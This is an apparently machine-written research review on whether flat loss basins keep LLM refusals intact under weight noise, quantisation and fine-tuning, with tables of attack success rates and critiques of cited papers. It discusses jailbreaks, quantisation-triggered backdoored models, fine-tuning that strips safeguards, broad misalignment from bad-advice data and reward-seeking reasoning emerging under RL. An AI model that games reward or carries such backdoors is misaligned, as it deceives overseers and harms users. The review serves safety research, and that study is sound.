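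Even so, almost all of the parent's movement is random. Dailey and colleagues estimate that for every unit it moves uphill, it moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions. Over 500 steps, this random movement adds up to about 0.002 per weight, twice the scale of the noise in a single offspring. The parent keeps its score because training corrects its course at every step, much as Forster and colleagues' simulated populations kept their fitness while their typical sequence drifted. But the score measures only performance on the puzzles, so training doesn't correct the effects of this movement on refusals. In this respect, refusals are like a stretch of genome that has no influence on replication.

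The comparison with evolution is only partial because all the offspring have the same parent, and the method discards them after scoring them. No lineage from a flatter region competes with them. The loss they share doesn't affect the next step, except where the curvature varies, which makes some directions slightly better than others.

The same is true of other zeroth-order methods, which train a model from its scores alone without calculating a gradient. A common version measures the loss at two points, one a small random step *sz* from the current weights *w* and the other the same step in the opposite direction, and estimates the gradient as

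*z* · (*L*(*w* + *sz*) − *L*(*w* − *sz*)) / 2*s*

The curvature raises the loss equally at both points, so the subtraction cancels its effect exactly. On average, the estimate still points down the slope of the noise-averaged loss, so a weak pull towards a lower trace remains. Qiu and colleagues describe one such method for language models, MeZO, which saves a lot of memory because it stores nothing to calculate gradients. It is much more practical than a population of competing models, but its pull towards flatness depends on the square of a step that users have good reasons to keep small.

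### Longer pretraining

If training selected for flatness, longer training should produce more robust models, but the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that the basins of language models widen during pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found instead that models with very long pretraining become more sensitive to weight changes, whether from fine-tuning or simple perturbations. The paper calls this catastrophic overtraining and reports it in several pretrained models of different sizes and designs.

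Part of the disagreement may be about what to measure. Suppose an early copy of a model has a loss of 3.0, which noise raises to 3.1, and a later copy has a loss of 2.5, which the same noise raises to 2.8. A researcher who measured the rise would call the later copy more fragile, because its loss rises three times as much. One who asked which copy still performs acceptably would call it more robust, because its loss is still lower after the noise. The answer may also depend on the direction in which the weights change, because a basin can widen in random directions while getting steeper in a few others.

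For safety, the rise is the more relevant measure, because the question is whether a model keeps what it learned before fine-tuning. The theory in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* implies that the damage is worst when the fine-tuning task is unlike the pretraining task, and that limiting how far fine-tuning can move the model may not prevent it. The paper also predicts that the trend towards smaller models will make things worse, because developers train them for longer to compensate for their size. It leaves open how much the optimiser, the data and the training objective matter, so longer training may not have this effect under every recipe.

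Dailey and colleagues found something similar on a much smaller scale: their model became more sensitive as its skill grew. In both cases, training had added something that noise could destroy. These results make it unsafe to assume that a well-trained model is flat, but they don't show that training favors sharp regions when equally good flat ones are available.

### Selection among behaviours

Reinforcement learning does involve something like a population, but its members are replies. The model produces many replies to the same request, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sets out how some standard learning rules, with very small steps, become the replicator equation, which is the quasispecies equation without mutation. A rule that also rewards variety corresponds to the version with mutation.

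*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this to the training of a language model. Under a common method that scores each reply against others to the same request, a behaviour's log-weight changes in each batch by

(learning constant) × (share of replies with the behaviour) × (average advantage in score)

A behaviour that appears in 1% of replies and has an advantage of 2 gains less per batch than one that appears in half of replies and has an advantage of 0.1. The report found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning was informative but could change dramatically during training. In a comparison across 318 training runs, combining that frequency with the behaviour's advantage in score gave better predictions.

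Training on scored replies is selection in nearly the biological sense, but it doesn't select for flat minima. A "mutation" here is a change from one reply to another, with the weights unchanged. A behaviour spreads because it scores well, and its score doesn't depend on whether it would survive noise added to the weights.

Such training may favour generality. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reasoning about how to earn reward with behaviours that score well without it. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, however rare it is at first. The boundary between the conditions where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework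 for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively.

A general strategy may also be more stable than a narrow one, which can work against safety. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that this broad misalignment is a more stable solution than misalignment confined to the original subject. If so, training that selects for stable solutions would help to spread the bad behaviour.

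### The dispute over the analogy

Researchers disagree about whether evolution is a useful guide to neural networks. The online discussion *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* contains the main arguments. Supporters of the analogy compare networks that lose old skills when they train on a new task to species that lose structures a new environment makes useless. They also compare networks trained to resist attacks, which often perform worse in general, to antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which often fare worse than others when no antibiotic is present. Supporters accept that better theories exist for particular questions, but think the analogy deserves some weight where knowledge is lacking.

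A critic replies that even a little knowledge of deep learning makes the analogy unnecessary, and that being able to fit it to known facts is weak evidence that it can predict new ones. The critic also argues that evolution and training favour different kinds of simplicity. Evolution can easily produce a very long chain of events in an organism's development, because a single mutation can set one off. A network has to produce its output in a small, fixed number of layers, which favours short computations.

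The two sides came closest to a test when they discussed learning rates. In evolution, a higher mutation rate can help a population escape from a poor peak. The critic asked whether a learning rate that repeatedly rises and falls should therefore beat one that only declines, and thought not. Another participant pointed to a proof that periodic step sizes can speed up convergence, but only for a well-behaved class of problems. A third argued that declining rates fit evolution anyway, because more complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates per letter of the genome. Since the analogy can fit either result, it doesn't help much in predicting which schedule works better.

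For flat minima, the formulas for gradient noise and free energy are a better guide than the general comparison with evolution, and they are less reassuring. Some evolutionary algorithms are formally equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in certain settings, but even that doesn't change the conclusion, because these algorithms assume that helpful mutations are rare and spread one at a time. Under those conditions, selection favors the highest fitness peak, and robustness to mutation matters very little.

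## Safety behaviour under weight noise and quantisation

Anyone who has a finished model's weights can add noise to them and test whether the model still refuses harmful requests, whatever training selects for. Random noise is the change most like mutation, so if flatness protects safety training at all, it should protect it against this noise.

### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the idea of a safety basin after testing four chat models with seven or eight billion weights each. They drew a random direction from a Gaussian distribution and rescaled it layer by layer, so that a step of 0.5 changed each layer by half the length of its weight vector. At points along this direction, they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. The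 attack success rate barely changed near the original weights but rose very steeply further out.

Part of the jump comes from scoring answers by whether they contain a refusal phrase. At a step of 0.5 in either direction, Llama-2-7B produced strings of unrelated words, which counted as compliance because they contained no such phrase. The loss of safety was real at −0.25, where the model still wrote fluently and began a tutorial on creating computer viruses, which it had refused to do before. The basin also appeared when Peng and colleagues used a judge model instead of refusal phrases.

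Chen and colleagues used the same idea without the rescaling, so every weight received noise of the same typical size. Each of their plots follows a single random direction, so they also tested how typical a single direction is, using Qwen2.5-7B. From 100,000 samples they concluded, with 99% confidence, that more than 90% of directions leave the AdvBench safety score exactly unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. At 0.02, the figure is more than 65%.

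The width of the basin is less certain than its shape. The raw scores for one direction in the same model show perfect safety only up to 0.001, and coding ability falls from 88% to zero by 0.006. Chen and colleagues give the basin in their theoretical example a scale of 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. These numbers are hard to reconcile unless the units differ, so the 90% result is better evidence that most directions behave alike than it is of how much noise the model can tolerate.

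Larger models had wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. Peng and colleagues also found a wider basin in the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. But size isn't the only influence, since the Mistral model with the narrow safety basin was about as large as the Llama and Qwen models. In three models that handle both images and text, safety had a narrower basin than basic text recognition. Chen and colleagues suspect that abilities added late in training, such as safety, are generally more fragile.

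### Why pass/fail scores have plateaus

A score can stay the same even when the loss changes. Suppose a model always gives its more likely reply, and it favours refusal over compliance by odds of about 150 to 1, a margin of 5 in natural log-odds. Noise in the weights randomly raises or lowers this margin, but the reply changes only if the margin falls below zero.

| Typical shift in the margin | Chance that the refusal flips |
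|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 16% |

The average loss on the refusal starts to rise with the smallest noise, but the score doesn't visibly change until the typical shift is about half the margin. If most refusals have similar margins, they start to fail at about the same noise level, so the basin has a steep wall.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tests this explanation on reward models, which score replies so that training can favour the better ones. Rounding reverses a reward model's preference between two replies when it shifts the gap between their scores by more than the original gap. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, at least 89% of the reversals involved a gap less than twice the typical rounding effect. The Gaussian formula was less reliable for chat models acting as judges. For a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6% of verdicts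 would be reversed, but 37.6% were. Some of these had gaps three to five times the typical effect. A wide margin therefore protects well, but less completely than the table suggests.

Margins also explain why Peng and colleagues found a basin for safety but only gentle slopes on three knowledge tests. Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety, but Chen and colleagues found basins for knowledge too when they marked answers as pass or fail. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring, saying that Peng and colleagues' knowledge tests used likelihoods.

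This explanation is consistent with the rewording that Chen and colleagues saw inside basins. Their noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B all refused to plan a hack of a government database, but in different words. Many wordings of a refusal can be almost equally likely while all of them are far more likely than compliance, so noise can easily change the wording without changing the decision.

Noise affects requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance differently. A successful jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals, may make compliance only slightly more likely than refusal, in which case noise can restore the refusal. Peng and colleagues found slightly perturbed copies of Llama-2-7B that resisted jailbreaks that worked on the original model. Kaya found a similar instability in 8-bit copies of three small models, whose likelihoods were almost identical to the originals'.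 In the test with forced openings, the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of requests, but the overall rate didn't change significantly because labels changed in both directions.

### Weight noise and 4-bit weights compared

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of change on Llama-3-8B-Instruct before trying a training method to limit the damage. They measured general ability partly by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step. To measure safety, they scored replies to harmful requests from the HarmBench collection in three ways. HarmBench's classifier checks whether a reply delivers what was requested, Llama Guard 3 classifies it as safe or unsafe, and a text search checks whether it opens with a stock refusal.

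| Change to the model | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No stock refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Weight noise, scale 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, scale 1.5 | 13.9 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise, scale 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |

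Rounding the weights to four bits roughly doubled the HarmBench rate but hardly affected perplexity. It worsened all three safety measures more than noise of scale 1.5 did, even though the noise did far more damage to general prediction. With noise of scale 2, the 4-bit model was still worse according to the HarmBench classifier, but the noisy model was worse on the other two measures.

A likely reason is that a badly damaged model often neither refuses nor gives useful harmful information. In an extreme case, Qwen2-7B's perplexity rose above 3,000 with 4-bit weights and activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while running). Its attack success rate was then 0% according to the HarmBench classifier and 100% according to the search for stock refusals.

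At the same perplexity, 13.9, the Llama model given the full 4-bit treatment has higher attack success rates than the noisy model, by 10 points on the HarmBench classifier and about 20 points on the other measures. Models that lose the same amount of general ability can therefore differ greatly in how much safety they lose.

The table can't show whether rounding does more harm than noise of the same size, because Liu and colleagues don't give units for the noise. They call it "absolute", but their strongest noise, 2, can't literally be the typical change in each weight, because Chen and colleagues' Qwen model lost its coding ability at 0.006. If the unit is a thousandth, the strongest noise is 0.002 per weight. Rounding to values 0.01 apart, as in the earlier example, typically moves a weight by about 0.003, so the rounding error could simply have been larger than the noise. The two changes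 also affect different weights. Noise of a fixed size disrupts groups of small weights the most, while rounding error is smaller in groups with a narrower range.

The gap in the HarmBench rates is also fairly small. The reported fractions suggest a test of 300 requests, so the difference between 16.7% and 21.0% would be 13 replies. The result wasn't repeated on Qwen2-7B, where 4-bit weights slightly lowered two of the attack success rates and left the third unchanged.

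### Random errors of the same size

To control for size, Kaya built random errors to match the real rounding error. The experiment began with two models that 4-bit rounding had changed in opposite directions. With the first eight tokens of a compliant answer already in place, the rounded Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% before rounding. The rounded Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

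Kaya then calculated the rounding error in each weight and made several altered versions of the full set of errors. Three versions shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three replaced them with Gaussian noise of the same overall size. Another reversed the sign of every error, so a weight that rounding had moved up by 0.002 went down by 0.002 instead.

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance |
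|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Same error, reversed | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| Average of six random errors | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |

The effect also grew roughly in proportion to the real error. Half the error made Llama-3.2-3B 5.8 points less compliant, but changed the likelihood it assigned to harmless text so little that a perplexity check would probably miss it.

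These results can be used to separate the effect of slope from that of curvature. In the second-order formula for the loss, reversing a change to the weights flips the sign of the slope term but not the curvature term. The same is approximately true of a rate measured over hundreds of prompts. Half the difference between the real and reversed results gives the slope's contribution, which is +4.6 points for Qwen and −7.0 for Llama. Half their sum gives the rest, which is +1.6 for Qwen and −3.3 for Llama. Most of the change therefore came from the slope, which the Hessian doesn't measure, so rounding a model's weights can make it more or less compliant even if it is very flat in the usual sense.

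Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error. This doesn't mean that rounding is more harmful than a typical random error. The six random errors changed Llama's compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. The real rounding error changed it by −10.3 points, which is less than two standard deviations from the random errors' average, so it could be an unusually large result of the same kind. There is some evidence of a more systematic effect in Qwen2.5-3B, where three related 4-bit formats and a separate method, AWQ, all raised harmful replies by 4 to 8 points. But two other 4-bit formats didn't, and those that did aren't independent tests because they all round the same weights.

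In evolution, selection acts on a lineage's average success over many mutants, and in that average the slopes cancel while the curvature remains. A 4-bit copy, by contrast, is like a single mutant that thousands of people download. Its users all get the effect of one particular error, even though such errors would average out to almost nothing over many different copies.

Rounding is also predictable, so an attacker can exploit it. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues on models that an attacker has prepared to behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantised. A basin measured with random noise offers no protection against this attack, because the attacker chooses weights that rounding will push in a harmful direction.

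### What happens in other quantised models

The rounding method can matter more than the number of bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format across six models. One common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, never changed the judged refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. AWQ and GPTQ also store weights in four bits, but use sample text to decide how to round them. In seven of the 11 copies made with these two methods, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of other answers held steady or improved. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8 points.

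*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) offers the explanation that methods like these choose the rounding that best reproduces the original model's numerical outputs, without specifically protecting refusals. A general loss has the same problem, because refusals make up too small a share of the total to affect it much. The paper also cites a finding that quantised models can recover up to 83% of sensitive information that earlier training had removed. This may be because such training moves the weights very little. If permitted values are 0.01 apart and training moved a weight by 0.001, the old and new weights round to the same value nine times out of ten.

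Even so, the method doesn't determine the result. Kaya's GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B had a jailbreak compliance rate 5 points lower than the original's, whereas the refusal rate of Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of the same model fell by 21 points on plain harmful requests. The two tests used different requests and software, so both results can be right. Kadadekar also looked for a cause inside the models and found that the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. But this was true across the AWQ and GPTQ copies generally, so it didn't predict which ones would stop refusing. Some quantisation methods also fine-tune the model, so *Q-resafe* (2025) tests them with useful, obedience-promoting and openly harmful data.

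Averages across models can hide large changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) measured how often small models refuse safe requests. Across all the models, the rate was 18.6% before quantisation and 19.1% at four bits, but it rose by 22 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. No model's rate changed significantly at eight bits.

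The measured effect depends just as much on the choice of test. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), GPTQ cut one model's score on multiple-choice safety questions from 76.5% to 34.7%. But its attack success rate on two sets of harmful requests rose by only 0.6 and 1.3 points, so the model still refused almost as often.

Refusal rates change little as precision falls, but can change sharply at two bits, somewhat like loss at the wall of a basin. In Kadadekar's models, formats of five to eight bits changed the judged refusal rate by less than 3 points, while a 2-bit format changed it by up to 16. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) shows a sharper drop when the intermediate results a model stores while writing are rounded instead of its weights. Gemma-2-9B refused 73% of harmful requests at full precision, 72%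 at three bits and 13% at two. Even when the overall rate is steady, the model may be refusing different requests. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell by only 2 points at four bits, but it complied with a fifth of the requests it had originally refused, and new refusals of other requests offset most of that drop.

### Do flatter models keep more of their safety?

No published study appears to have measured flatness across many safety-trained models and checked whether the flatter ones keep more of their refusals after quantisation or fine-tuning. Most of the work above measures either a model's tolerance to noise or its behaviour after quantisation, but not whether one predicts the other.

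Peng and colleagues come closest to testing whether flatness keeps safety training intact. Their VISAGE score is the average share of harmful requests a model doesn't comply with as its weights move along random directions, up to half their own length. Llama-2-7B scored 85 and Vicuna-7B scored 73. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, Llama complied with 85% of AdvBench requests and Vicuna with 89%, the order the scores predict. But with only two models, a meaningless score would match the order half the time, and both models had lost nearly all their safety.

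VISAGE doesn't isolate flatness either. A model that refuses more often to begin with gets a higher score even if its basin is no wider. The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. Removing the system prompt from an early version of Mistral-7B lowered its score from 74 to 21 with no change to the weights.

A rough comparison between two studies does not support the prediction. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ lowered the refusal rate by 12 to 16 points in Mistral-7B and by 21 to 23 points in Llama-3.2-3B, although Mistral's narrower safety basin might suggest that Mistral would lose more. The two studies used different versions of both models, and Kadadekar's Llama was less than half the size of the Mistral, which could account for its larger loss.

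## Safety behaviour under further fine-tuning

Noise and rounding change a model's weights in no particular direction, but each step of fine-tuning changes them to lower the loss on the new data. That loss usually has no term for safety, so a model can stop refusing harmful requests without raising the loss, much as a gene can decay once selection no longer acts on it. Fine-tuning could also be worse than such decay, because gradient descent may keep moving the weights in a direction that happens to weaken refusals. The fourth link in the prediction, that fine-tuning resembles random change, therefore depends on which direction the weights move.

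### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues compared random directions with the most damaging one, and also included fine-tuning directions in the comparison. They moved the weights the same distance along each direction. To get a fine-tuning direction, they subtracted Qwen2.5-7B's original weights from its fine-tuned weights, then stretched the difference to the length of a random vector.

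The fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes and depended heavily on the training data. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, the developer's version for very long inputs, looked much like a random one. One pass through the Alpaca instructions gave a direction with a narrower basin and steeper walls. Training on harmful examples gave the direction described earlier, along which only safety collapsed quickly.

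The long-input model is the best evidence for the fourth link, but it's a weak test. Chen and colleagues chose it because its training data resembled the original data, and a developer updating its own chat model may well include examples of refusals. If this developer did, the further training itself kept the model safe. The Alpaca run is closer to what an outside user would do, and moving the weights in its direction did more damage than moving them in a random direction.

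Chen and colleagues also compared two sets of programming examples for the same tasks, one with hidden security flaws and one with safe code. The basin for general knowledge was equally wide along both fine-tuning directions, but the safety basin was much narrower along the direction from the flawed code. Someone who checked only general knowledge after fine-tuning would see no difference between the two sets.

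### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Stretching every direction to the same length hides how far real training runs go. Chen and colleagues also measured those distances, and the last column below compares each one with 0.0038, the distance at which their smoothing bound guarantees only 50% safety.

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved | Multiple of 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on harmful examples | 0.071 | 18 |
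| Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 | 65 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 | 820 |
| Return to the base model, before chat training | 26 | 6,800 |
| Change to the long-input version | 152 | 40,000 |
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | 251 | 65,000 |

Every training run in the table moves the weights less than the noise the model tolerates. Chen and colleagues conclude that these runs stay inside the basin, and say this confirms that benign fine-tuning there preserves abilities. But distance alone can't support that conclusion, because by this measure the run on harmful examples stays deepest inside the basin. The base model, which never had the chat model's safety training, is also within the radius of the tolerated noise, at only about a tenth of that distance from the chat model.

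The smoothing bound accounts for the worst direction, so its guarantee shrinks quickly with distance. With the same noise scale of 0.003 and average safety score of 90%, the guaranteed score is only about 2% at a distance of 0.01, the edge of what Chen and colleagues call the guaranteed region. For the shortest training run in the table, it is less than one in 10¹¹⁰.

The noise can be 65,000 times longer than 0.0038 because it spreads over some seven billion directions. It typically moves the weights by only 0.003 along any single direction, so testing with noise reveals almost nothing about what happens 0.07 away along one particular line. Suppose a model becomes unsafe once its weights move more than 0.0038 in one direction, and is safe everywhere else. Random noise crosses that boundary 10% of the time, so the noisy model scores 90%. If the starting point moves 0.0038 to the boundary,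 half of the noisy copies are unsafe. This model meets the bound exactly, so the noise test alone cannot give a stronger guarantee.

A wider basin would strengthen the guarantee, but not by enough. Guaranteeing 50% safety after the longer Alpaca run would require the model to score 90% with noise of about 2.45 per weight. That is roughly 800 times the noise in the example, and the model had already lost its coding ability at 0.006.

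Chen and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to do less harm than random noise, because it is meant to improve the model. This is reasonable for abilities that the new data exercise, but ordinary fine-tuning data rarely exercise refusals. They also argue that larger models should be safer to fine-tune, because they have wider basins and need smaller weight changes to learn a new task. In theory, the change needed shrinks towards zero as a network becomes infinitely wide, though they acknowledge that current models do not fully meet this condition.

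None of this protects against people who deliberately fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards. Earlier research has shown that this can be done with little data.

### How a harmless task could lead to unsafe weights

If fine-tuning often damages safety behaviour more than noise does, something must push the weights along the few directions that matter for safety. Springer and colleagues propose that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can do this, even when the new task seems unrelated to safety.

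They measure damage by the fall in the log-probability of ideal safe replies. They assume that the model starts out giving these replies exactly the right probabilities, so the damage has no slope at the start. A small change *D* in the weights then causes damage of about ½*D*ᵀ*FD*. The Fisher matrix *F* takes the place of the Hessian here, and researchers estimate it from the gradients of the log-probabilities. For a random step of length *η* in a model with *n* weights, the average damage is

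*η*² · Tr(*F*) / 2*n*

With a trace of 10,000, eight billion weights and a step of length 1, this is less than one millionth, which is negligible.

Real fine-tuning can do harm in two ways. The gradient may have a component in the sensitive directions from the start. The distance moved in those directions then grows in proportion to the training time *t*, and the damage grows with *t*². Alternatively, the gradient may start out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and turn towards them later. Springer and colleagues give three conditions for this second case, which they call the alignment instability condition:

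- Low-rank sensitivity: a few directions account for nearly all of the curvature in *F*, and the curvature in each is at least *λ*.
- Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient starts with almost no component in those directions.
- Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient turns towards those directions, with a strength of at least *γ*.

A two-weight model shows how curvature coupling works. Weight *a* affects only the new task, while weight *b* also controls refusals. Both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is −*a* + *ab*, and the damage to safety is 50*b*², which has a curvature of 100.

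At the start, the fine-tuning loss slopes down along *a* and is level along *b*, so a check of the gradient would show no threat to safety. But the slope along *b* equals *a*, so as training increases *a*, gradient descent starts to push *b* below zero. After a short time *t*, *a* is about *t* and *b* is about −*t*²/2, so the damage is about 12.5*t*⁴. It is 0.001 at *t* = 0.1, 0.02 at *t* = 0.2 and 0.33 at *t* = 0.4, so each doubling of the time multiplies the damage by about 16.

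This fourth-power growth is the paper's main result. It could explain why safety sometimes seems to fail suddenly, especially since a reply doesn't change until refusal becomes less likely than compliance. It also suggests a weakness in defences that identify the sensitive directions once and remove that part of the gradient. In the example, the gradient at the first step has no such part to remove. Removing the slope along *b* at every step would work there, but in a real network the sensitive directions can rotate during training, so a defence would also have to keep identifying them.

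### Problems with the fourth-power law

The paper states the law as *λγ*²*t*⁴, but this counts *λ* twice. The formal definition of *γ* multiplies the turn in the gradient by the square root of *F*, so *γ* already includes the sensitivity of the directions. In the example, the slope along *b* changes at a rate of 1 and the square root of the curvature is 10, so *γ* is 10. The correct damage, 12.5*t*⁴, is *γ*²*t*⁴/8. Multiplying by *λ* again would make it 100 times too large.

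The proof in the paper's appendix ends with *γ*²*t*⁴, without the extra *λ*. The extra *λ* would be right if *γ* measured the turn without weighting it by sensitivity, as it does in the informal version in the paper's introduction. The mistake affects predictions of the size of the damage, but not the fourth-power dependence on *t*.

More seriously, the proof omits an error term of order *t*³. When *t* is small, *t*³ is larger than *t*⁴ (100 times larger at *t* = 0.01), so the error could cancel the growth that the proof is supposed to establish. The two-weight example avoids this problem only because its safety damage is exactly a parabola. The proof as written therefore doesn't establish the law for real networks, though a proof with stronger assumptions might. Any small overlap between the initial gradient and the sensitive directions also has to become negligible before the fourth-power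 term dominates, so at best the law describes a stretch of early training that begins some time after the first step.

The loss of safety is inevitable only when all three conditions hold, although Springer and colleagues call it "structurally inevitable". If the fine-tuning loss in the example were just −*a*, weight *b* would never change. The theory shows how an unrelated task could damage safety, but not that any particular task has the necessary coupling.

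### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested for low-rank sensitivity by calculating gradients for 100 safe replies. In each part of the network they examined, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. Some concentration was inevitable, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues in a matrix with thousands of rows.

Guo and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it used 100 refusal examples and 100 science questions. Before safety training, the largest eigenvalues accounted for 49% of the measured total for refusals and 27% for science questions. Sensitivity was therefore concentrated in both cases, but more so for refusals.

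To find out whether fine-tuning moves into the sensitive directions, Springer and colleagues calculated an Overlap Score, *D*ᵀ*FD*, from the actual change in the weights. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, both by adjusting every weight and with LoRA adapters. A judge model rated the replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). These are the average ratings for five of the datasets:

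| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to weaken safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
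| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |

When training adjusted every weight, the Overlap Score was higher for bad advice and openly harmful data than for ordinary data. The selected Alpaca examples did a lot of harm, but their score didn't clearly differ from those of ordinary datasets. Qwen3-1.7B's rating was nearly as bad after the mathematics problems as after the medical advice, so a low score for ordinary data would miss much of the harm done by the mathematics problems.

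With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, so a matrix calculated before fine-tuning becomes a poor guide. This is a serious limitation because adapters are the most common published modification. The score also requires the fine-tuned weights, so people can use it to identify possible harm before running a safety test, but only after training.

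The table also contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful. Llama-3.2-3B's rating fell from 1.11 to 1.10 after LoRA fine-tuning on either the dialogue summaries or the mathematics problems. The drop is negligible, but the paper describes an increase as unavoidable.

These experiments tested whether sensitivity is concentrated and whether overlap accompanies harm. They did not measure curvature coupling or how damage grows over time, so the parts of the theory that go beyond simple gradient overlap remain untested. A direct test looks feasible, at least in a small model, because the condition requires only one Hessian–vector product (the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss multiplied by its gradient), although Springer and colleagues say the necessary curvature calculation takes too much compute.

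### Flat refusals that still fail

Guo and colleagues came close to directly testing whether flatness protects refusals. They measured the sharpness of each layer by the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher matrix, using refusals as the target replies. Safety training made most layers about 100 times flatter by this measure. Fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples then raised the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

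Part of the explanation may be that the measure does not separate flatness from confidence, as was the case with curvature in Walter and colleagues' classifiers. It is based on squared gradients, which are close to zero when a model gives a refusal a very high probability. Safety training that makes refusals more likely will therefore make them look flatter, even if it does little to stop later fine-tuning aimed at making the model comply.

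Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning, sharpness in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They argue that this sharpening makes refusals fragile. But they measured it when the model was already less inclined to refuse, and lower confidence would also increase the gradients. The sharpening may therefore be as much a result of the lost refusals as a cause. Swapping internal activity between the safe and fine-tuned models gives stronger evidence that the final layer matters, because swaps in that layer had the largest effect on whether the model refused or complied.

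Guo and colleagues also checked whether the damage came from a few examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Fine-tuning on the examples with the most conflict, those with the least or a random selection weakened refusals to a similar degree. This fits Springer and colleagues' idea that a path can start out harmless and become harmful later, but doesn't test it specifically. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) finds that fine-tuning on outliers selected from harmless datasets severely damages safety. Guo and colleagues accept that conflicting outliers are enough to break safety, but argue that they aren't necessary.

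### Gentler fine-tuning

The amount of damage also depends on the training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) argue that poor settings, rather than an unavoidable trade-off, often cause the loss of safety. In tests of Llama models on several ordinary datasets, they reduced unsafe replies from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, while maintaining performance on the new task. They identified unsafe replies by keyword matching, which can mistake an unusual refusal for compliance, so the size of the improvement is more informative than either percentage.

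How far the weights moved explains some of this. In Chen and colleagues' two Alpaca runs, a learning rate 3.3 times as high moved the weights 12.6 times as far. If both runs had moved the weights in the same direction and damage grew with the square of the distance, the run with the higher learning rate would have done about 158 times as much damage.

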